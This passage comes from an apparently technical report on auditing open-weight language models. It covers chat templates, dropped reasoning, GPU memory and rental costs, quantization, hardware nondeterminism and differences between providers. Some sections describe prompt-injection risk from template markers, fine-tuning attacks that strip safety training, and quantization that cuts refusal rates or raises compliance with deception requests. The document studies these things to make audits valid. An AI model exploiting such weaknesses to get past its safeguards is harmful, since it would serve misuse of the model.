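Moonshot's API runs a renaming step and the Enforcer alongside the model, and whether an auditor should reproduce them depends on the audit. An auditor who wants to check Moonshot's published scores has to rebuild both. Someone studying what a criminal could do with the downloaded weights may prefer to leave them out, or to test with and without them.

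Developers can also change templates after a release. According to the changelog in FriendliAI's copy of the K2 model card, Moonshot updated the template on July 15, 2025 to fix a bug that broke tool use over several turns. Three days later it revised the template again and changed the default system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Two audits of the same weights that month could therefore have used different prompts, and a reader could tell only if the auditors had recorded which version of the template they used.

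K3 has a milder version of the parser problem. According to vLLM's launch notes, the model occasionally writes a tool call in a format its parser doesn't recognize, and the engine then returns an empty list of calls. The fault is intermittent and varies with the prompt and the run, so a few successful trials don't rule it out. vLLM advises operators to retry when the list is empty. An auditor would do better to save the raw output as well, because it shows whether a call was lost or the model never made one.

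### Harmony and K3's prompt program

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called Harmony, in which the model writes each message to a channel. The analysis channel holds reasoning, the final channel holds the answer, and the commentary channel holds tool calls and any notes to the user about them. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without the format, but says that vLLM and providers handle the formatting for their users.

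In August 2025, developers had three inconsistent descriptions of the Harmony prompt format to work from: OpenAI's written guide, its Harmony software library and the template on Hugging Face. In a discussion on OpenAI's page for gpt-oss-120b, a user pointed out that the template treated any text before a tool call as reasoning, while the guide allowed for a note that the user could see. The same user found that the model's settings file didn't list the end-of-tool-call marker as a stopping point, so the model kept writing past it. A Hugging Face engineer explained that the template followed the library because much of the format was still changing during development.

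Another user complained that the template ended earlier answers with a different marker from the one in the guide. This time an OpenAI developer replied that the library was right and the guide was wrong. An engineer who followed the guide would have given the model a slightly incorrect conversation history. Nobody in the discussion reported measuring how much any of this changed the model's scores.

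K3 has no text template. Most open models have one written in Jinja, a small language for filling in text, but Moonshot wrote a Python program that produces K3's token sequence directly, which has a security advantage. The markers that separate a system instruction from a user's message are special tokens. If an engine assembles the prompt as text before converting it to tokens, the text of a marker in a web page could be converted into a real marker, and the model might take part of the page for an instruction. vLLM's code for K3 encodes markers as special tokens and anything from a user or tool as ordinary text. A test of whether hidden instructions can hijack K3 could therefore give different results on software without this protection.

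Other software can't read the format. A contributor to Moonshot AI's K3 repository noted that users can reach the program only by allowing remote code, which is probably why vLLM's launch command enables it. There is no Jinja template for programs that look for one, such as llama.cpp, which many people use to run compressed models on ordinary computers.

Within hours of the release, Unsloth, a company that publishes converted models, posted its own Jinja version. The same contributor compared it with Moonshot's program and posted the results on Unsloth's page. The prompts matched exactly in 419 of 824 conversations without tools and in none of the 1,176 conversations with tools. Some of the mismatch was only in the order and spacing of the tool descriptions, and nobody measured whether this affected K3's answers, but another difference could clearly mislead the model.

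In the contributor's example, the model calls one tool for the weather in Zurich and another for the time. The time tool finishes first and returns "14:00", then the weather tool returns "18C". Moonshot's program matches each result to its request by ID number and restores their order. Unsloth's version labeled results by position, so it would give the model "14:00" as the weather. Tools that run at the same time often finish out of order, so this error could occur regularly in an agent test.

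The contributor's own template matched Moonshot's program in 24,000 randomly generated conversations, but another user found that it failed in llama.cpp because one of its variable names clashed with a built-in function. The contributor then fixed the template. These comparisons come from someone promoting ChatLint, a template checker, but anyone can repeat them without loading the model or using a graphics processor.

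Other models have faulty templates too. toolcall-lint's *Tool-calling compatibility*, a one-person project, checked 20 model families on August 19, 2026. It managed to load 18 templates and recorded nine failures to meet requirements that the developers had documented or confirmed. Each failure shows that some valid input produces a wrong prompt, but a particular audit might not include that input.

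### Templates and refusals

A template can also affect whether a model refuses a question. The contributor to Moonshot's repository noticed that K3's program silently skips any message whose role it doesn't recognize. One such role is "developer", which OpenAI now prefers to "system" in its API for instructions from the model's operator. Suppose an auditor tests whether K3 follows an operator's instruction to refuse questions about drug doses, and the harness sends that instruction as a developer message. Unless the engine converts the message first, K3 never receives it. K3 then answers a question about doses, and the harness records a failure to follow the instruction. If the auditor sends the same words as a system message, K3 might refuse. The contributor found the problem by reading the code and did not test any refusals.

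*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) measured the effect of a template mismatch, though in an unusual setting. It compared methods for restoring a model's safety training after someone had undone it by further fine-tuning. It reported the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that get through. After repair with a method called SSRD, Llama-2's rate was 3.1% when it ran with the same template as in the attack and 46.3% when it ran with a different one. With another method, RESTA, the rate ranged from 2.3% to 66.9% depending on how well the templates matched. The study's own method kept the rate on Llama-2 between 2.1% and 2.4% whatever template the attacker had used, but only if the defender ran the model with the recommended template.

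These effects are very large, but the experiments used models that someone had tampered with and then repaired, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. The safeguards of an intact modern model may depend much less on the template. The figures matter most for an auditor who tests modified copies of a model, because a repair could appear to work with one template and fail with another.

Auditors can easily create a prompt format mismatch by accident. In lm-evaluation-harness, a common tool for running benchmarks, the chat template has to be turned on with a separate option. Otherwise, the harness sends a chat model plain text that isn't formatted like the conversations the model was fine-tuned on. If an auditor forgets the option in a test of refusals, the results may reflect the missing template.

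### Reasoning that the harness throws away

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a task with several steps, the harness can either send this reasoning back to the model with the next request or leave it out. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format has no standard place for the reasoning, so many harnesses keep only the answer.

MiniMax (2025) measured how much this reduces the performance of its model M2. The largest drop was on Tau², which tests the model as a customer-service agent with access to tools.

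| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

Epoch AI describes the 23-point gap on Tau² as a difference between MiniMax's API and the standard Chat Completions API. But MiniMax compared runs that kept the earlier reasoning with runs that discarded it, and it blames the Chat Completions format for the lost reasoning. An auditor can therefore avoid the problem without MiniMax's API if the engine and the harness both pass the reasoning along. MiniMax recommends its own API in the same post and doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so the sizes of the gaps are less certain than their direction.

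The correct way to send a model's earlier reasoning back to it varies by model and server. Moonshot AI tells K3 users to return the complete message they received, not just its "content" field. K2.6 drops earlier reasoning by default. The setting that preserves it has one name in Moonshot's API and another in vLLM and SGLang, according to Hugging Face's copy of the model card. Moonshot turned this setting on for its reported K2.6 score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. An auditor who kept the default would be testing a different configuration and might blame the hardware or the engine for a lower score.

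The card also gives an example of what happens when earlier reasoning is dropped. A user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its reasoning but gives the user only the first three. The user then asks for the other two. If the harness has kept the reasoning, the model can look them up, but otherwise it has to make up new ones. If an auditor drops the reasoning in a deception test over several turns, the model answers later questions without the reasoning behind its earlier answers in its context.

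### Output limits, prompts and scaffolds

Reasoning also counts toward the output limit, the maximum number of tokens the model may write in one reply. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* warns that with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model can use them all on reasoning and never reach an answer. It recommends at least 32,768. The sample code on K2.6's model card sets the limit to 4,096, while Moonshot allowed 98,304 tokens in its reasoning benchmarks. An auditor who copied the sample code into a harness could get a much lower score than Moonshot's from the same weights. vLLM similarly warns that low scores for K3 come more often from cut-off answers than from wrong ones, and advises testers to check for cut-off answers first.

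Changing the prompt can change a model's score on the same questions. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested GLM-5.2 on three sets of competition mathematics problems using a prompt that Z.ai had published on the model's Hugging Face page. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were "5-10% lower" without this prompt, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the score. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 outscored DeepSeek V4 Pro by about two points or less on two of the three sets. Under either interpretation, a 5% drop would have put it behind DeepSeek V4 Pro on both.

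CAISI doesn't explain why the prompt helps. The prompt may lead the model to reason more carefully, or it may only put the answer in a form that the scoring program can find. In the second case, the model would be just as good at mathematics without the prompt, and its lower score would be a measurement error. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would usually show which explanation is right.

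Prompts matter less on some other tests, including GPQA-Diamond, where Epoch AI's prompt variations made no significant difference. But the four public harnesses it compared have different default temperatures (0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0), and Moonshot recommends 1.0 for K2.6 when it reasons. An auditor who accepts a harness's defaults may therefore override the developer's advice without noticing.

For agents, the scaffold has a much larger effect. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Because a scaffold changes the prompts, sampling settings and tools, among other things, these figures don't show which change matters most. CAISI says its scores on the same benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

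Epoch AI recommends choosing the scaffold according to the purpose of the test. A simple, standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, while assessing the most a model can do requires one of the leading agent products. Using a leading product takes more engineering work and makes the result harder for others to reproduce, but it is safer for an audit of dangerous capabilities because someone who misuses the model can pick whichever scaffold works best.

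## Memory, hardware and the cost of self-hosting

An auditor who self-hosts a model needs enough memory to hold it, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). A short formula gives the amount:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + cache + overhead

Running a model takes memory for its weights, a cache and overhead. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of requests running at once. Overhead covers temporary results and the engine's working space. As a rule of thumb, Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights alone.

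Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At the original 16 bits each, they take 810 GB of memory, which requires eleven NVIDIA H100 GPUs with 80 GB each. A text of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens, adds 123 GB of cache and raises the number of GPUs to twelve. Storing the parameters at 8 bits each halves their size to 405 GB, so a standard server with eight H100s is enough.

### Why rarely used experts still need memory

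Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. These 104 billion belong to the 16 experts chosen in each expert layer, two shared experts that process every token, the attention layers and some smaller components.

The total number of parameters determines how much memory K3 needs, while the 104 billion used per token mainly affect its speed. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, points out that a small network called a router chooses the experts again for each token in each layer, and can pick any of them. Moonshot AI designed K3's router to use the experts evenly. If it does so perfectly, a text of 300 tokens will use more than 99% of the experts in a layer. An engine that kept some experts in slower storage would have to fetch them constantly.

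### Why K3 fits on eight B300s but not on eight B200s

K3 stores most of its parameters in 4 bits, so the formula gives 1.4 TB for the weights. The actual checkpoint is 1,560.94 GB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, according to Spheron and Hyperstack, another GPU rental company. It is larger because the 4-bit format adds a scale factor for every 32 weights, and some parts of the model, including the attention layers and the image encoder, use 16 or 32 bits.

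The extra 161 GB determines which servers can run the model. A server with eight NVIDIA B300s has 2,304 GB of memory (288 GB each), which leaves about 743 GB for cache and overhead after the weights are loaded. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB (192 GB each), which is 25 GB too little for the weights alone. An auditor who planned for 1.4 TB might rent eight B200s and run out of memory near the end of loading. Nine would hold the weights, but these GPUs normally come in servers of eight, and K3's 896 experts divide evenly among 16 GPUs but not nine. vLLM also gives 16 B200s as the minimum.

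vLLM's developers say K3 "can barely fit" on a server with eight B300s, which seems odd when a third of the memory is free. However, splitting a model among GPUs takes more memory than the formula suggests, because each GPU may need its own copy of some parts. Spheron describes a setup with 32 H100s in which the model takes up about 1,908 GB in total, 350 GB more than the checkpoint. Only 3.6 GB per GPU remains for the part of the cache that grows with the text. At LMSYS's figure of about 27 KB per token, this is enough for roughly 130,000 tokens. A test that filled K3's million-token context window would need about 28 GB.

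### What a week of testing costs

The table gives Spheron's prices on November 12, 2026, for four setups that can run K3. The weekly cost assumes the auditor rents one setup for 168 continuous hours, and excludes storage and staff time.

| Setup | Total memory | Per hour | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | $53.92 | $9,059 |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | $70.40 | $11,827 |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | $83.52 | $14,031 |
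| 32 H200s | 4,512 GB | $106.24 | $17,848 |

These are spot prices, for spare capacity that the rental company can take back without notice. Losing one GPU stops the whole model, and the auditor then has to load 1.56 TB again. Reserving GPUs on demand avoids this but usually costs more. On July 30, Spheron's on-demand price for B200s was $7.50 per GPU per hour, or about $20,000 a week for 16. Spot prices also change quickly, and Spheron's H100 price doubled in a single afternoon. Hyperstack reports a spot price of $64 an hour for its own K3 deployment, or about $10,750 a week.

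Running the test questions may be only a small part of the bill. If an auditor ran the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond eight times and the model wrote 30,000 tokens per answer, it would write 47.5 million tokens in all. Spheron measured 2,073 tokens per second for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on eight B300s handling 64 requests at once. At that speed, the test would take a little over six hours and cost about $340. Most of the week would be left for installing software, finding faults and repeating tests, and the auditor would pay the same rent whether or not the GPUs were busy.

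Older GPUs can be far more expensive. Spheron cites a deployment on 32 H100s that produced 14 tokens per second across four simultaneous requests, and calls this speed fine for evaluations. At that speed, the same GPQA-Diamond test would take 39 days and cost about $66,000. More simultaneous requests or faster connections between the GPUs would help, but the small cache limits how many long answers the setup can handle at once.

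One auditor can run K3 on a single server. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors, but that is for a service with many users. With B300s, it would cost more than $72,000 a week at Spheron's prices.

### Earlier models and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Solaiman and colleagues estimated the cost of buying GPUs to run two leading open-weight models of early 2025. Llama 3.1 405B needed at least $200,000 worth of H100s at 8-bit precision and $300,000 worth at 16-bit, assuming about $25,000 per H100. DeepSeek V3 needed eight H200s, which cost $256,000 in total. These figures exclude servers and electricity.

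The paper appears to overstate how much memory DeepSeek V3 needs. It gives the model's size as about 1.3 TB and the 16-bit version's requirement as 2.5 TB, while the eight H200s in the recommended server have only 1.13 TB. The model has 671 billion parameters, which take about 0.67 TB at the 8 bits DeepSeek used and 1.34 TB at 16 bits. The 8-bit version therefore fits on the recommended server.

K3's weights take more than twice as much memory as DeepSeek V3's, even though K3 uses about half as many bits per parameter. But an auditor who needs the model for a week can rent eight B300s for less than half the 2025 purchase price of one H100.

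Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The checkpoint is the same size as K3's. Spheron ran the model on one server with eight B300s, but had to cap simultaneous requests at 256 to start the engine.

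Software that runs one version of a model may not run the next, even on the same hardware. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI replaced some of K3's full-attention layers with sparse ones to process long texts more efficiently, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article by 问舟 (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome). Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists custom code, and its loading instructions include the setting that allows remote code to run. An auditor who had tested K3 in August could rent the same type of server for K3.1 Pro but would need an engine that supports the new layers.

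### The computing power academics have

Computing power for AI is concentrated in industry, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that this can put academic researchers at a disadvantage. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing, especially on large general-purpose models, and that academics were turning to pretrained models that companies had released openly. These findings concern research output, so they don't show how many GPUs a typical laboratory has, and they predate models as large as K3.

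Three recent studies each used four or fewer GPUs at a time. Li and colleagues tested thousands of Hugging Face models on a single A40. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, ran their benchmarks on one A100. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, used two or four GPUs at a time. Just holding K3's weights would take twenty A100s with 80 GB each. The researchers may have had access to more equipment than they used, so these studies are weak evidence of what they could afford.

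Researchers who share a university cluster may also have to ask its administrators to upgrade the GPU driver. vLLM's ready-made K3 package for NVIDIA GPUs needs driver version 580 or later, and researchers with an older driver would otherwise have to build vLLM from source.

### What quantization does to an audit

With 4-bit quantization, Llama 3.1 405B's weights would take about 203 GB instead of 810 GB, and four H100s could hold them with room for some cache.

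In a simple version of the method, the software takes a group of 128 weights, finds the smallest and largest, and lays out 16 evenly spaced values from one to the other. It then replaces each weight with the nearest of these values. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the values are 0.05 apart and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. Two widely used 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to reduce the effect of this rounding on the model's output.

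K3 didn't need this treatment to reach 4 bits because, as NVIDIA notes, Moonshot trained it with 4-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onward. The released model is already 4-bit, so an auditor would be testing an altered version only if they compressed it further.

Developers usually check a compressed model by testing whether it still writes well and answers questions correctly. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether such a check also shows that the model's safeguards are intact. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It measured each version's writing quality and how often it refused harmful requests.

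In nine versions, writing quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least ten points. Seven of these were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, where the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the main quality score rose by more than eight. An auditor who checked only quality would have approved this version for testing safeguards, and then reported that the original model's safeguards were far weaker than they are.

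The number of bits doesn't predict how much quantization changes a model's refusal rate. Kadadekar also tested versions in GGUF, a file format used by llama.cpp. At a common GGUF setting of roughly 4 bits, refusal rates, as counted by an AI judge, changed by less than three points for all six models. The largest change was 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ. Some of the gap may come from the engine or chat template, because GGUF models often run on different software. An auditor who reports only that a model was "4-bit" leaves out information readers need.

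AI judges labeled the answers. A second judge relabeled 11,470 of them and agreed with the first on about 90%. The second judge's labels didn't change the classification of any of the dangerous versions.

Agnihotri and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 prompts per test. An AI judge scored the answers.

| Share of prompts | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | Simple 4-bit |
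|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with a request to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complied with a harmful request | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Followed explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Satisfied an ordinary user request | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

The 11-point rise in deception under simple 4-bit quantization is larger than chance would normally produce with 300 prompts. The rise of about four points in compliance with harmful requests is within that range, and compliance fell under AWQ and 8-bit quantization. All four versions of the model scored almost the same on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, so an auditor who relied on that test would have missed the change in deception.

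A breakdown in the model's writing can also be mistaken for a loss of safeguards. When Agnihotri and colleagues compressed the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits, its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 57% to 78%, but the share of its answers that were highly repetitive also rose, from 3% to 42%. When asked for a cruel insult, for example, the model repeated itself about "insinuating" things. At least part of the apparent rise in compliance may therefore come from useless answers.

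Other studies disagree about whether quantization weakens or strengthens safeguards. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that the direction of the effect varies between models and methods. Some earlier work reviewed in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that moderate quantization may make a model harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards). An auditor therefore can't correct for quantization by adding a fixed amount to the score.

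An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which compressed models changed some answers while overall accuracy stayed flat. It also cites a finding by Razan and Shivam that the refusals most likely to disappear are those that were weakest in the original model. This would matter most in an audit of borderline requests.

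Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models, which researchers can easily run in several versions. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* cites work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods than smaller ones. A 68-point drop in a model with 1 billion parameters is therefore a poor guide to the effect on one with hundreds of billions. Few auditors could measure that effect, because they would need to run the large model uncompressed for comparison.

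An auditor who can afford to run only a compressed version could rent a larger server for a day, run a sample of the same prompts on the released model and compare the answers one by one. If that is too expensive, the auditor should limit the conclusions to the compressed version. Such an audit can still be useful, because many people who download a large model, including those who want to misuse it, will run it in compressed form.

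### How hardware changes the score

Even with the same weights, prompts and settings, a model can give different answers on different hardware. Yuan and colleagues show that rounding often makes runs differ even at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the most likely next token. Many auditors use this setting and expect every run to be identical.

Many models calculate in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a GPU adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, their sum, 0.0043, is just large enough for the final result to round up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, the result rounds back to 1 each time. The type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (how many requests the engine processes together) can all affect the order of the additions.

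These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model wrote a different word in each run, and everything after that word could then differ. Models that reason at length have more opportunities to diverge.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero. They ran each model in 12 setups that varied the GPU type (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. The length of its answer to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens.

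AIME has 30 questions, so nine points is fewer than three questions. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, varied by less than two points on both tests. Hardware is therefore a serious source of error mainly when a test is short and the answers are long. Many agent tests fit that description, although Yuan and colleagues did not study agents or refusals.

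Calculating in 32 bits instead of 16 removed almost all the variation. Storing the weights in 32 bits would double the memory they need, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, a tool for vLLM that stores them in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. Auditors who can't do this can run the test several times with some randomness and report the average with error bars, because a single run at temperature zero doesn't show how much the result might vary.

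The precision of K3's calculations also depends on the type of GPU. K3 is designed to use 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, the intermediate values that pass through the model. B300s can process this combination directly. H100s can't, so the engine converts the weights to 16 bits during the calculation and uses 16-bit activations.

On AMD chips, the precision of K3's calculations can depend on the version of vLLM. One setting in vLLM's instructions for K3 makes the expert layers use 4-bit activations in versions built since mid-September 2026. That setting has no effect in version 0.30.0, which uses 16-bit activations. An auditor who upgraded vLLM between two tests could change the precision without editing the launch command.

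## Why rented access does not settle the problem

A provider charges only for the tokens an auditor uses, so a test through an API can cost far less than a week on a rented server. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested 104 endpoints (each one provider's deployment of one model) on OpenRouter with 36,918 short questions and paid $7.20 in total. But the provider decides how to run the model, and the auditor sees few of those decisions.

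### What the provider decides

The provider picks the inference engine, its version and the precision of the weights. OpenRouter shows a precision for many endpoints, but some providers don't state one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies, only two of which disclosed a practice that could change a model's answers. Together AI mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new prompt resembles an old one.

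The provider also applies the chat template and can add its own text before the customer's message. Providers usually bill for this text, so it can be detected. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the input token counts reported by 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter with the counts that each model's official template should produce. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints. Some of these had hidden system prompts, but a different version of the template would also change the count, and neither necessarily makes the answers worse.

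At one endpoint for Kimi K2.5, the provider charged Parikh for 19 more tokens than other providers did for the same question. The surplus fell to one token when Parikh sent a system prompt, so the provider had probably been adding default instructions that a customer's system prompt replaces. An auditor who sent no system prompt would have tested the model with instructions they had never seen.

Providers can also cap the length of an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the same checkpoint scored 0.08% on a mathematics test with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Providers' limits are much higher, but a current model may need tens of thousands of tokens for a hard question.

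Safety filters are harder to detect. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) lists them among the things that can differ between hosts of the same model. If a filter blocks a harmful request, the harness may record a refusal even though the model never received the request. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the host's filter.

Finally, providers update their deployments without telling customers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that each endpoint reported for the next token. They found 37 lasting shifts large enough to suggest a change in the model, the software or the hardware. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius would not give details,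 although Nebius said it made changes regularly. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 shifts, but also for most of the endpoints, so this is weak evidence that they change more often.

The shifts averaged 0.86 per endpoint per year, so a week-long test would rarely run into one. If changes come at random, an auditor who repeated the test a year later would have a better than even chance of testing a changed deployment.

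### How far scores differ between providers

Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on five open models, changing only the provider. The models were GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking, the September 2025 release of Kimi K2, the Instruct version of Qwen3 235B, and gpt-oss-120b at each of its three reasoning levels. To save money, Epoch AI averaged four runs per provider, while evaluators usually average 8 to 32. The software retried failed requests up to three times and scored the question as wrong if every retry failed.

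Scores varied between providers for every model. Epoch's chart for GLM-4.6 covers 15 providers. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Together AI and Fireworks scored around 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%. Epoch found several causes across the five models:

- Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived at once. This happened most with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
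- AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through OpenRouter) returned empty or incomplete answers that had not reached the token limit.
- SiliconFlow and Cerebras, among others, cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised.
- A few answers took longer than the ten minutes that Epoch's software allowed, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter.

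Epoch left out some providers because their token limits were too low. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens, which Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras did not allow.

Scoring failed requests as wrong answers widens the spread. Suppose a deployment gets 80% of questions right when it answers, but half of its requests fail. Under Epoch's rule it scores 40%, the same as a deployment that answers everything and gets 60% wrong. An auditor who kept retrying until every question had an answer would report 80%. Epoch normally retries this way for its published benchmark results, but counted errors here to show how much trouble providers cause. The 40-point gap for GLM-4.6 is therefore good evidence that some providers were unreliable, but not that they were running a much worse model.

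A provider's results can depend heavily on how the auditor connects to it. Fireworks scored around 80% through its own API, while the refused requests and incomplete answers occurred when Epoch used Fireworks through OpenRouter.

Retrying doesn't remove every error. A provider may return a cut-off answer as if it were complete, and the harness then marks it wrong. Dropping failed questions can inflate the score, because the questions that time out are likely to need the longest reasoning. The remaining questions would then be easier than the full test.

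GLM-4.6 was newer than Qwen3, and providers served it worse. Epoch says other releases have followed the same pattern, with early bugs that providers fix over time. Part of the gap may come from answer length. The Qwen3 version was an Instruct model, which doesn't reason at length before answering, so token limits and timeouts would affect it less.

In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared providers of gpt-oss-120b on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. It ran the test 32 times per provider at high reasoning effort. The providers' median scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3% (reproduced in Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

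CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed versions of open models and advertises that they keep their original accuracy, had the lowest score. The other providers scored between 80% and 93.3%, a difference of four questions out of 30, and six of them shared the top score. Microsoft's Azure scored 80%, and a Microsoft engineer explained that an old version of vLLM had ignored the reasoning setting and run every request at medium effort. Microsoft fixed this within days, and by August 20 Azure had reached 93.3%, while Amazon had slipped from 83.3% to 80%. An audit through Azure in early August would have understated what the model could do, and nobody could have reproduced its result three weeks later.

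### Moonshot's check on tool calls

Multiple-choice and mathematics tests don't show whether a deployment can use tools. After users complained that Kimi K2 behaved differently across providers, Moonshot AI built a 4,000-request test that compares each deployment's responses with those from Moonshot's own API. The test exposed faults in how vLLM ran Kimi K2.

It gives two scores. One is the share of tool calls that are valid, meaning that they fit the format the request specified. The other, F1, measures whether the deployment calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's API:

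F1 = 2 × requests on which both call a tool ÷ (requests on which the deployment does + requests on which Moonshot's API does)

Moonshot's API results vary between runs because the model's answers are partly random. Repeated runs of the September 2025 version of K2 matched each other with an average F1 of 84%, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. The table gives some of that version's results from November 15, 2025, as published in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

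| Deployment | Tool calls | Valid | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

On Together AI, K2 called tools at the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. Baseten, AtlasCloud and Volc had almost the same share, close to the results for plain vLLM and SGLang. They may all have lacked an equivalent of the Enforcer, the component that restricts K2 to valid calls on Moonshot's API. On Groq, the calls were valid but often came on different requests from Moonshot's.

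Nebius called a tool on 644 requests, about half as many as Moonshot. Even if Moonshot had also called a tool on all 644, Nebius's F1 would have been only 67%. In an audit of whether an agent will take a harmful action, Nebius's deployment could make the model seem much less likely to act than it is.

A provider's good results with one model don't guarantee good results with the next. All of DeepInfra's tool calls were valid with the September version of K2, but only 87% were valid with K2 Thinking. Chutes had the lowest F1 for K2 Thinking, at 68.1%. It called tools on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while Moonshot's own API called them on 1,958.

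Moonshot competes with the companies it ranks, and it uses its own API as the standard for correct behavior. But it has published half of the requests and the scoring program, so others can check the results.

When it released K2.6, Moonshot replaced the test with a broader set of six checks, described in its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The first confirms that the deployment enforces the recommended sampling settings, since wrong settings had caused a significant portion of the odd scores that users reported. Others cover images, tool calls and coding. A mathematics test with very long answers can catch cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. Running all six checks took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A hosting company can manage that, but an auditor would have to repeat the relevant checks for every provider they considered and after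 any update.

### Comparing a provider with the released weights

Benchmark scores are a crude way to tell whether a provider is running the right model, because two different models can get the same score. Gao and colleagues proposed model equality testing, which compares the answers themselves and checks whether the provider's could have come from the released weights.

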